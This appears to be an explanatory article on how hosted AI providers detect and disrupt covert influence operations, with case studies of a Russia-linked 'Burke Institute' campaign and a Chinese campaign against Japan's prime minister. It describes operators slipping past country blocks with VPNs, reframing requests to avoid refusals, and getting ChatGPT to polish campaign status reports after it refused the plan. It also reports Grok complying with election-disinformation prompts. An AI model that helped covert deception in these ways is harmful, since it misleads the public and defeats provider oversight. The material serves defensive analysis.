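# How providers of hosted AI models defend against influence operations

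## Influence operations, hosted AI models and defence in layers

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The people who run one, called operators, usually post under invented identities, or personas, posing as local voters, journalists or activists. For years operators wrote this material by hand or copied it from elsewhere, but many now draft part of it with generative AI models. The strongest of these models run on the servers of providers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that sell access to them. A provider can sometimes notice an operation among its users and interrupt it before anything reaches the public, but it can also misjudge the political writing of many innocent users.

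### What counts as an influence operation

Researchers define influence operations slightly differently. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines them as covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience, whether the message is true or false and whoever sends it. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) includes efforts to influence public debate or political decisions that rely at least partly on covert activity, and reserves "disinformation" for the deliberate spreading of falsehoods. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (OpenAI, 2024) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) share a definition based on whether the people behind the attempt conceal their identity or intentions.

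All of these depend on concealment. A party that prints a manifesto under its own name is campaigning, and a ministry that buys a labelled advertisement is advertising, however slanted the text. Someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith is mistaken, not running an influence operation. An operation can also use true material. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole genuine emails from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and released them through an invented "hacktivist". Operations can be domestic as well as foreign. In 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas with links to Brazilian lawmakers.

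Some cases are hard to classify. After Chinese state media bought Twitter advertisements attacking the Hong Kong protests in 2019, Twitter stopped selling advertising to any state-controlled media. In *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, François (2019) expected Twitter to have trouble telling such outlets from independent public broadcasters. She also warned against treating every pseudonym as deceptive, because a ban would silence vulnerable people and barely hinder a well-funded intelligence service.

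This definition makes an influence operation hard for a provider to recognise from a request alone. OpenAI's rules in 2024 prohibited content falsely attributed to nonexistent authors, and automated systems that pose as real people. Neither rule depends on the opinion expressed. But a request for twenty short comments against military aid to Ukraine might come from a campaign volunteer or from an operator, and the provider would see the same text. The deception happens later, when somebody posts the comments under false names, usually on another company's site.

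### How people reach a hosted model

The simplest way to use a hosted model is through a chat product. A person opens an account, types a request and reads the answer, and the provider holds the account details, the network address and the conversation.

Businesses more often use an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests without anyone typing them into a chat window. The provider sees a stream of requests, perhaps thousands an hour, under a key that identifies the customer's account. The customer may have built a product on top, such as a writing assistant, with its own end users. The provider then sees the customer and whatever text the product passes along, but may know nothing about the person who wrote it. Goldstein and colleagues pointed to this gap in 2023 and listed one possible remedy, which was to forbid customers from building applications that let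 others enter arbitrary text. That would close the gap, but it would also rule out most chatbots.

Because a provider controls the model and access to it, it can have the model decline a single request, cap the volume of output, suspend an account or revoke an API key. Revoking the key of a customer with a popular product cuts off every end user of that product, including lawful ones. A provider can trace an old output to an account only if it has stored that output, which means storing everyone else's outputs too.

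A provider can't directly see what happens to text after it leaves its servers. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. A provider also may not see all the drafting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operators who use different AI models at different points in their work. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor those copies or shut them off.

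### Four places to intervene

The debate about what providers should do effectively starts with a January 2023 paper by Goldstein and colleagues. OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collaborated on it, following a workshop of 30 specialists in October 2021. Goldstein and colleagues called the exercise speculative and acknowledged that several of them worked for AI developers. They started by listing four things a propagandist needs, each of which gives someone a chance to intervene: a model that writes realistic text, dependable access to it, a way to spread the output, and an audience the output can influence.

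When building a model, a provider could design it so that its output carries a detectable statistical trace. Researchers at Meta did something similar for images by training on pictures with imperceptible alterations, and the trace survived even when only 1% of the training data had been altered. It is doubtful that this would work for text, because a social media post is short and leaves little room for a hidden pattern, and an operator might find and remove any pattern strong enough to detect.

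The paper offers more options for controlling access. A provider could ask applicants what they want the model for and cut them off if their use drifts from that purpose, admit only trusted institutions, limit how much each user can generate, review unusually heavy users, or block certain kinds of request. OpenAI once used the first of these methods for its API, then replaced it with a faster, more automated sign-up. This illustrates the paper's main concern about access controls, which is that they work only if most providers adopt them. Every provider has a commercial reason to drop onerous checks, and operators can go to whichever provider checks least. Later work has nevertheless proposed going further and analysing customers' patterns of use for signs of abuse.

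Once the text is in circulation, the provider needs help from social media platforms. It could store its outputs and compare them with posts that a platform sends because they look inauthentic. A match would identify the provider's account that generated the posts, and the platform might then use that account's other outputs to find fake profiles it had missed. Small edits defeat exact matching. Approximate matching is less certain, though it becomes more reliable when there are many posts to compare. This approach doesn't cover encrypted channels.

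At the last stage, when the content affects readers, a provider could offer tools that put a claim in context or point out flaws in an argument tailored to the reader. These tools may themselves be biased, and people may rely on them too much.

To compare measures like these, the authors proposed four tests. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build the measure. Social feasibility is whether the people who would have to adopt it can do so under existing law, have a reason to, and can act without waiting for others. Downside risk covers censorship, political capture, bias and other side effects. Impact is how much the measure would reduce the threat. A measure that does well on one test may do badly on another. In the authors' example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would have complete impact but is impossible, while warning people about such text is easy but does little.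 None of the measures they examined passed all four tests, so they argued for combining several.

OpenAI reported in May 2024 that over three months it had disrupted five influence operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. All five had used its models to generate material for posting elsewhere. OpenAI could now report what the operators had asked for and where its models had refused, and it saw no sign that its services had meaningfully increased the audience of any of the five.

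### The arithmetic of layers

In safety engineering, defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards in series, so that one may stop what another has let through. It is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the idea to techniques for making AI systems themselves safe. That is a different problem from policing users, but the probabilities work the same way.

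Suppose a provider has three layers of defence: the model's refusals, a classifier (a separate program that scores conversations for likely misuse), and an investigator who reviews accounts. Suppose also that each layer stops 70% of an operator's attempts and misses 30%. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%. If a single cause defeats all three, whatever passes the first layer also passes the others, so 30% gets through and the second and third layers add no protection. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

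Most real arrangements will lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose one attempt in ten has a feature that none of the three layers can detect, and the layers miss the other attempts independently. For each layer still to stop 70% of all attempts, it must miss two ninths of those others. The share that gets past all three layers is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)³, or about 11%, four times the figure for full independence. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot reduces it only to about 10.2%. A fourth layer that stops 70% of all attempts, including those the others cannot detect, reduces it to 3.3%.

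Repeated attempts and false positives complicate this calculation. If an operator has a 2.7% chance of success per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. However, one comment is of little use to an operation that needs thousands, and a layer that bans accounts can turn one detection into the loss of everything the operator had set up. Layers that work independently catch more operators, but they also wrongly block more legitimate users. If each of three layers independently blocks 1% of legitimate users, together they block almost 3%, compared with 1% if all three make identical mistakes.

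There are good reasons to expect the layers to fail together, most obviously that several may look at the same evidence. The requests OpenAI found in 2024 included translating text and changing double quotation marks to single ones, which nobody would refuse. A classifier that reads only the same request has no more information than the model had. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company concentrates on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. This is the sensible response, but it requires looking at much more of what people do.

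Layers of defence may also share a model, since providers use their own AI in their investigations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), about software that AI systems write, defend and test, warns that stages using the same model have common blind spots, so a flaw introduced at one stage tends to be missed at the next. Using a second model from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on standard tests. In one collection of questions, two models with no publicly stated direct relationship, one from Google and one from the firm Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. These results are discouraging, but they come from test questions rather than disguised propaganda, so the size of the effect in misuse detection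 is unknown.

A provider can weaken every layer at once through its own decisions, such as cutting its investigations budget or hesitating to offend a large customer. Dung and Mai list among their general causes of failure an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the cost in money or performance of keeping a system safe. An operator can also get past all of a provider's layers by switching to another provider's model, which is known as displacement.

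The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert survey of AI risks, recommends layers of defence that are independent as well as overlapping, and its 2025 edition includes controls outside the model. Dung and Mai go further and argue that a safeguard whose weaknesses differ from those of the other layers can deserve priority over a more reliable one that shares their weaknesses. For a provider, this favours layers that draw on different evidence. An identity check relies on who the customer is, a refusal on the wording of the request, an account investigation on weeks of activity, and a tip from another company on information the provider could not have seen itself.

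### Actor, behaviour and content

Investigators commonly describe an operation under three headings that François set out in 2019: the actor who runs it, the deceptive behaviour that makes it look bigger or more genuine than it is, and the content it spreads. She argued that each calls for its own remedy. Finding actors is work for threat intelligence, the branch of security that tracks hostile groups. Deceptive behaviour resembles spam and consumer fraud. Judging content requires content moderation, which raises difficulties over free expression. She thought regulators focused on content too much because it is the part everyone can see.

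The "Bad Grammar" case from OpenAI's 2024 report illustrates the scheme. The actor was a previously unreported network that OpenAI linked to individuals in Russia. Its behaviour included using the models to debug code apparently meant to automate posting on Telegram, then to generate replies to particular posts. At least a dozen Telegram accounts appear to have published these replies, and some personas took opposite sides under the same post. The content concerned Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and American politics, and included some of the model's refusal messages, which the operators had posted without noticing.

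A company that acts on behaviour can avoid judging opinions. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it cited coordination and the use of fake accounts, not the content of the posts, although later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs in the material. This approach protects a company against charges of political bias, but outsiders have to take many of its claims about behaviour on trust. François noted that platforms know much more about actors and behaviour than anyone else does. The same is true of AI providers, whose own reports supply most of the public evidence on these cases.

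Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes extending the scheme with a fourth heading, distribution, and Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds degree and effect. By August 2026 OpenAI was arranging a case under actor, AI activity, non-AI activity and impact. This separates what happened on its own service from what its investigators had to find elsewhere.

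### How far an operation has spread

Providers generally assess an operation's impact with the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published in 2020 for investigators who find an operation while it is still running. These investigators seldom know what the operators wanted and cannot poll the audience before and after, but they can see where a message has spread. They first identify the insertion point, the community where the operators planted the message, and then look for breakout moments, when people outside the operation carry the message into a new community. They use these findings to place the operation in one of six categories.

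| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and was dead within a couple of hours |
| 2 | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network on three platforms whose reactions came from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several platforms, with breakouts on them | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press took it up |
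| 4 | Mainstream media carry the message | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, from a fake Iranian-run website, that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A celebrity or leading politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the Democratic Party's chairwoman after the 2016 email leak |

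A category rates an operation at one point in time, so an operation's category can rise or fall. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company that ran fake American accounts. In September 2014 it was on several platforms with little breakout, in 2016 it reached the top of the scale, and by October 2019 it was on one platform with limited breakout. Bad Grammar stayed in Category One because it posted only on Telegram and hardly anyone replied.

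The scale was an improvement on raw counts. News outlets had reported that as many as 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the Agency's posts, but that figure left out every other platform and could not show whether the posts had changed anyone's mind. Nimmo acknowledged that the scale cannot show this either. He gives the awkward example of two opposing rallies that the Agency organised in Houston in May 2016. They count as Category Six because the invitation told people to bring firearms, but fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, with an estimated 60 people on the other side, and nobody was hurt.

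Measuring an operation's effect requires comparing what people did with what they would have done without it, the standard SKEMA Publika insists on in *Maps Without Destinations* (2026). Such comparisons are rare. Goldstein and colleagues cite one that compared Twitter users who had interacted with Agency accounts in late 2017 with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Without such a comparison, a low category after a provider has banned the accounts is ambiguous, because the ban may have stopped the operation from growing or the operation may not have been going to grow anyway.

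EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* presents the scale alongside several rival measures, which use different names for what they measure. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a more specific objection, that the scale suits operations designed to go viral and some operations are not. It quotes Anthropic, which in April 2025 asked for new ways to assess operations built on relationships and on acceptance within a community. A persona that spent months winning the trust of forty people in a single forum would be placed in Category One no matter how much it changed their minds.

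## Blocked countries and customer identity: the Burke Institute campaign

OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia. On 25 August 2026 it reported that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated there. The users had connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make traffic appear to come from another country. Their main purpose was to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts with a street address in Israel. They had got past OpenAI's access control, the first layer of defence a provider can set up.

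### What the operators did with ChatGPT and without it

The operators wrote their requests in Russian. They mostly asked for short posts and comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. The text appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some of it came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and some from accounts of apparently ordinary users that posted little except the institute's articles. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked it for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian.

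The more unusual part of the campaign was the institute's website, and OpenAI found that its models had not written the articles there. Somebody registered the site in February 2025 and filled it largely with other people's research. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked, all linked to the site's supposed experts, were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration policy, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. Another text called Germany's former governing alliance the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the text was probably a machine translation. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, along with hostile reports on Western countries. OpenAI's models had not produced those reports either.

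In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found that the site listed at least three current and former experts from her think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. According to the summary printed above her article, the operators used ChatGPT to build the institute itself, including its papers and index, but that is not what OpenAI reported. For *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reached another listed scholar, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, who said she had no association with the institute. Others on the list had died before the institute existed.

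The institute rejects the accusations and said in a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post that it publishes original research and credits its sources in full. That is hard to reconcile with a sample in which 34 of 36 publications were copies. It is less clear who runs the institute. OpenAI found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented it at conferences, but said it could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia. Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* relays a report by the German magazine Der Spiegel that connects the institute to Dor Moriah, an Israeli charity with alleged ties to the Russian foreign ministry. Neither organisation answered the magazine's questions.

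OpenAI's investigation began with AI-generated posts on social media. OpenAI's security teams traced these posts to the accounts that had produced them, according to Ynetnews. OpenAI did not explain how it made the match, but the lead came from the operators' published posts rather than a check on their location. OpenAI also passed information to Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram.

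Few people saw most of the posts, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, but the Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. The follower counts are weak evidence of what ChatGPT contributed, because for most of these channels the only output OpenAI describes is a logo and some summaries for the operators' own use.

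### Country blocks, phone numbers, payment and volume

The simplest form of access control is to compare a user's network address with a list of supported countries. This stops casual users and businesses that want to buy the service openly. But an operator can get round it by paying for a VPN, as several other reported operations have done, so it does little to stop an organised campaign.

A country block also lets a provider close an account without judging the politics of what the user wrote. But it applies equally to a Russian opposition activist who uses a VPN to reach ChatGPT and read the foreign press. *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), from the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, mentions reports that users in Russia and other unsupported regions had lost access to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, after connecting through VPNs. Stricter enforcement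 may well hurt these users more than it hurts people running influence operations, since a funded team can replace a lost account. Providers also can't easily tell the two groups apart by language, because many people who write in Russian live elsewhere.

Providers can also ask for a phone number or a payment card. Each extra account then costs a little money, and the records can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. Cards also show where they were issued, which is an obstacle for someone in Russia, where Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in March 2022. An operator with a budget can pay someone elsewhere to supply the number or card. But these checks may shut out people who have no bank account or who share a phone with their family. A payment check also doesn't cover free accounts, which are enough to write a few comments a day.

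Rate limits cap how much one account can generate. If a limit amounts to 200 comments a day, an operation that wants 5,000 a day needs 25 accounts. One person could open those in an afternoon if each takes only an email address, but if each requires a different person's passport, the operation has to find 25 willing people. Rate limits are therefore much more effective when accounts are hard to open. A rate limit would probably have made little difference in the Burke case, because the operators wanted isolated promotional posts rather than a large volume of them.

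Rate limits can accidentally affect heavy users with ordinary reasons, such as a researcher working through a large archive or a small developer whose app has suddenly become popular. Providers therefore offer tiers with higher limits for customers who have paid for a while or proved who they are, which favours established companies over newcomers. A provider can also slow down a single account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lists throttling among the steps the company may take when it suspects a violation. This seems a sensible response to weak evidence, because wrongly throttling a user does much less harm than wrongly banning one.

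### Identity checks in 2026

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where banks must establish who their customers are. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a version of these checks for API customers to use its most advanced models. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an organisation may have to supply its legal name, address, registration or tax number and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with public records. An individual may have to photograph a physical government ID from a supported country and take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

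Anyone who fails OpenAI's check keeps the access they already had, so the check protects only particular models and features. This limits what it can do about influence operations, because an operator does not need the newest model to write a Substack comment.

Anthropic started checking identities in April 2026, at first in a "small number of cases", according to the company's words in Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. An outside firm, Persona, examines the user's ID and selfie. Anthropic has given two rather different accounts of who has to do this. Its *Identity verification on Claude* mentions access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety or compliance measures. In June, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesman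 said that the privacy policy's new ID requirement applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal.

To pass a check like this, an operator needs a different real person for each account, each with a valid document and willing to show their face. That costs far more than a VPN and gives investigators a name to follow. But a state can find such people, and a commercial firm that runs influence operations for clients can register as itself, because the check doesn't establish what a customer intends to do. Even the Burke Institute, with an address in a country where OpenAI offers its service, might have produced acceptable paperwork.

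The most worrying reports of wrongful exclusion concern Anthropic. In October 2026 Meduza described complaints from Russian citizens who said Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. One was a paying user living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country and region and does not mention citizenship.

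The passports may not have caused the bans. Anthropic had not commented, and its letter to the user in Georgia cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations without naming any. People who passed the check had no reason to post about it, so the complaints don't show how common the problem is. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some Chinese citizens say they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others say they could still use Claude. If nationality was a factor, the check penalised emigrants, some of whom presumably left because they opposed the government whose propagandists the provider wants to keep out.

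Small developers have a different complaint. In a 2025 post on OpenAI's own forum, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-standing customer says the system accepted a valid ID, then refused them without giving a reason or allowing a second attempt. One post is poor evidence of how often such errors occur, but OpenAI's help page confirms that its staff cannot manually override a result and will not give further details of a decision, so a developer who is wrongly refused may have no way to correct it.

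### Vetting by purpose and by ownership

A provider can also ask what a customer wants the model for. OpenAI does this in a programme that gives security researchers capabilities it withholds from ordinary accounts. Applicants may have to describe their organisation and the defensive work they have planned, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that approval is not automatic. Individuals must also pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, since 1 September 2026, individuals have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, or return to standard access.

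Reserving a capability for vetted customers suits hacking, where the dangerous capability is fairly distinct and few people have a legitimate need for it. It works badly against propaganda, because writing a persuasive comment in good English is one of the most common uses of a chatbot, and restricting it to vetted customers would shut out nearly everyone.

Vetting makes more sense for intermediaries. Since 20 November 2026 OpenAI has required its own approval for services that connect their users directly to its models, such as "routers" that pass requests to whichever model the user picks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that these services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. An operator who relied on a careless reseller would have to find another one. However, an app that only uses a model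 inside its own features does not need approval on that basis, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). OpenAI therefore learns no more than before about the end users of most products. The expense of review and investigation will be hardest for the smallest intermediaries to bear.

None of these checks helps when someone takes over the account of a customer who has already passed them. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service and selling that access to others.

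The broadest exclusions depend on who owns the customer. In September 2025 Anthropic complained that companies from countries it does not serve were still reaching its models, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore barred organisations under the control of such countries wherever they operate, including any more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A revised policy, in force since 12 November 2026, also covers majority stakes held by individuals in those places. OpenAI appears to be moving in a similar direction. Mitchell's *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was restricting access for higher-risk entities and jurisdictions.

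Anthropic's stated reasons for the ownership rule concerned espionage, military use and the copying of its models more than propaganda, but the rule could still remove some influence operators. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The rule covers the state bodies if their governments are on the excluded list, but not a privately owned firm in a supported country that works for those governments under contract. Owners can also conceal their control by using someone else's name. This takes lawyers and time, but the provider would need reliable ownership records to notice.

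The rule may also cost the provider hundreds of millions in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The rule shuts out every employee of a Chinese-owned company in Singapore or Germany, whatever the company does.

### The American proposal for cloud companies

Providers have adopted all these checks under their own policies. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed to make identity checks compulsory in a neighbouring industry, for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. These companies and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes and verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a way to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services against the United States. The proposal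 also covered foreign customers who train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the lawyers Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned clients that the duties could be burdensome and that the definition of infrastructure was "expansive". The definition included content delivery networks, domain name services and proxy services, which relay a user's traffic much as a VPN does.

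No final rule seems to have followed the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal drew its authority from two executive orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025, but the requirement for identity checks came from the other, issued in 2021.

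The rule would probably not have stopped the Burke operators anyway, because they used a finished chat product and the rule covered rented processing power and storage on which customers run their own software. It might have exposed an operator who ran an open-weight model on an American company's servers, or who hid behind an American proxy service, but either could have used a foreign company instead.

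A newer rule does require checks on customers, but its purpose is to control exports of advanced chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required data centres, among others, to investigate whether their customers have owners in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. The rule applies to companies that use significant volumes of computing power, far more than someone needs to generate a few hundred social media posts with a chatbot.

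### Privacy and anonymity

One objection to identity checks is that they create a store of passport images and face scans that somebody may steal or sell. A developer predicted in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a 2025 forum post, that users' biometric data would be auctioned when a partner company went bankrupt or was hacked. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that consumer privacy advocates have similar concerns and that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about the concentration of identity data with vendors. Persona, for example, also supplies age checks for ChatGPT and the gaming platform Roblox.

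Anthropic replies that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and does not train models on them. Persona encrypts the data and may use it only for verification and fraud prevention. These measures reasonably address the fear that Anthropic itself will misuse the data. They offer less protection against a breach at Persona, where storing the images in one place is part of the risk.

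Anonymity is harder to protect. A person who asks a chatbot to help draft criticism of their government may have good reason not to identify themselves with a passport, even if they trust the provider completely. Anthropic promises not to share identity data with outsiders except in response to valid legal demands. Encryption can't prevent such disclosures, because the company would be handing the data over deliberately.

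The best approach is to ask for identity only where the risk justifies it and let everyone else use the ordinary service without it. OpenAI's check for API customers roughly follows this principle. Anthropic also describes its checks as limited, but it has not disclosed what share of users will face one, and a user who must pass a check to keep an account cannot use the service anonymously. The drawback of leaving the ordinary service open is that the Burke operators needed nothing more for their campaign.

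## A refused request: the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) linked the account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. Refusals are the second layer of defence, after control of access. ChatGPT refused this request, as OpenAI intended, but the operation apparently went ahead anyway.

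### The plan and the status report

Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user's plan for responding to her had six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about her. They would attack her position on immigration by emailing complaints to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents. They would use fake accounts and local internet users to stir up anger over the cost of living. They would accuse her of far-right leanings, and they would play up American tariffs to distract people from relations with China. Finally, they would spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

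After the refusal, the user came back at the end of October with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered five of the six topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the user, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched several hashtags, one of which translates as "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag and found small numbers of posts using it from late October on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, an artwork-sharing site. Some carried memes, including one with Takaichi pasted into a photograph of a Japanese nationalist. In November the same memes appeared with a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. One YouTube channel used both versions for the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their own Japanese. None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's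 models, but one Pixiv account listed four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, which suggests that the operators had another image generator.

Hardly anyone saw the posts. By 28 November, no copy of the YouTube video had more than four views, posts on X typically had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably saw only what was left of the campaign, because the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. If that figure is right, the removals damaged the campaign far more than the refusal did.

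ChatGPT refused to advise a user who had already worked out most of a plan, and nobody knows whether its suggestions would have improved that plan. It edited status reports for the same user. This was a gap in the safeguard, but OpenAI learned from the reports that the campaign had gone ahead. If ChatGPT had refused to edit the first report, the user might never have submitted the others.

### "Cyber special operations"

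The user mainly used ChatGPT to edit these reports, which described "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against foreign politicians and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams in other provinces. The user claimed that the operations used thousands of accounts and covered more than 300 foreign platforms. The reports also mentioned that staff ran Chinese open-weight models locally, where no provider could refuse their requests.

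The user referred to more than 100 tactics, many of them closer to harassment than to propaganda. In one case, operators spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had described such a rumour in 2023. In another case, operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI could not check the claim about the immigration officials or the staffing figures.

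Some of these numbers are too unflattering to be boasts, although officials may exaggerate in reports to their superiors. In one update, the user wrote that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms and that fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. Such counts are a poor measure of the harassment's effect, because a campaign can discourage someone from posting without attracting an audience. The user also reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely.

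### How a provider produces a refusal

A refusal starts with a written policy on what users may do, which the provider then has to train or instruct the model to follow. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost any text, including a smear. In a later stage of training, people or other models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred ones more likely. If the raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to a smear, the model learns to decline similar requests. The provider can also put standing instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of every conversation.

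As a further check, one classifier may score the request before the model answers, and another may score the answer before the user sees it. A provider can adjust a classifier without retraining the model, which is useful when operators change their methods. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the model or a filter has stopped a request. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) could tell in one case because the API of the Chinese company Moonshot returned a content-filter error for 55 of their 200 requests for posts critical of China.

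The written policy can matter a good deal. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, asked the major chatbots to draft a hundred prompts for generating fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but xAI's Grok complied. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), the center's Lawrence Norden recalled that Grok had written in its answer that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. He guessed that this came from Grok's published system prompt, which did not include election disinformation in its list of forbidden uses. But in later runs Grok wrote the prompts without this explanation, so the omission may not have been the only reason.

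### Requests that look harmless

The Takaichi request was easy to refuse because the user explained what the plan was for. Users can request most of the work in an influence operation without explaining its purpose. For example, a request for one comment about the cost of living in Japan looks ordinary.

Researchers who design refusal tests have the same difficulty. Williams and colleagues (2025) admitted in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* that much of what they asked for could look "anodyne at face value". In one prompt, they requested a Twitter biography for a left-wing resident of a particular British town. Someone building a fake account might start with that request, but a novelist might make it too.

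Whether a model refuses therefore depends heavily on how the user presents the request. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested models on producing fallacious arguments about 80 claims. The average refusal rate varied only from 19.3% to 30.3% between claims, but changing the presentation took some models from refusing nearly everything to refusing almost nothing. A model can reasonably consider a user's purpose, since a teacher and a propagandist may need the same paragraph, but it has only the user's word for what that purpose is.

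### Do models refuse to write political disinformation?

Williams and colleagues wrote 2,200 prompts for an imaginary election influence operation in Britain and gave them to 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. Half of the prompts concerned false voting information, such as a changed election date, and half concerned invented stories about 50 members of Parliament. The prompts covered four stages of an operation: a news article, a fake account, a post from that account and a reply. The researchers used no tricks to get past refusals.

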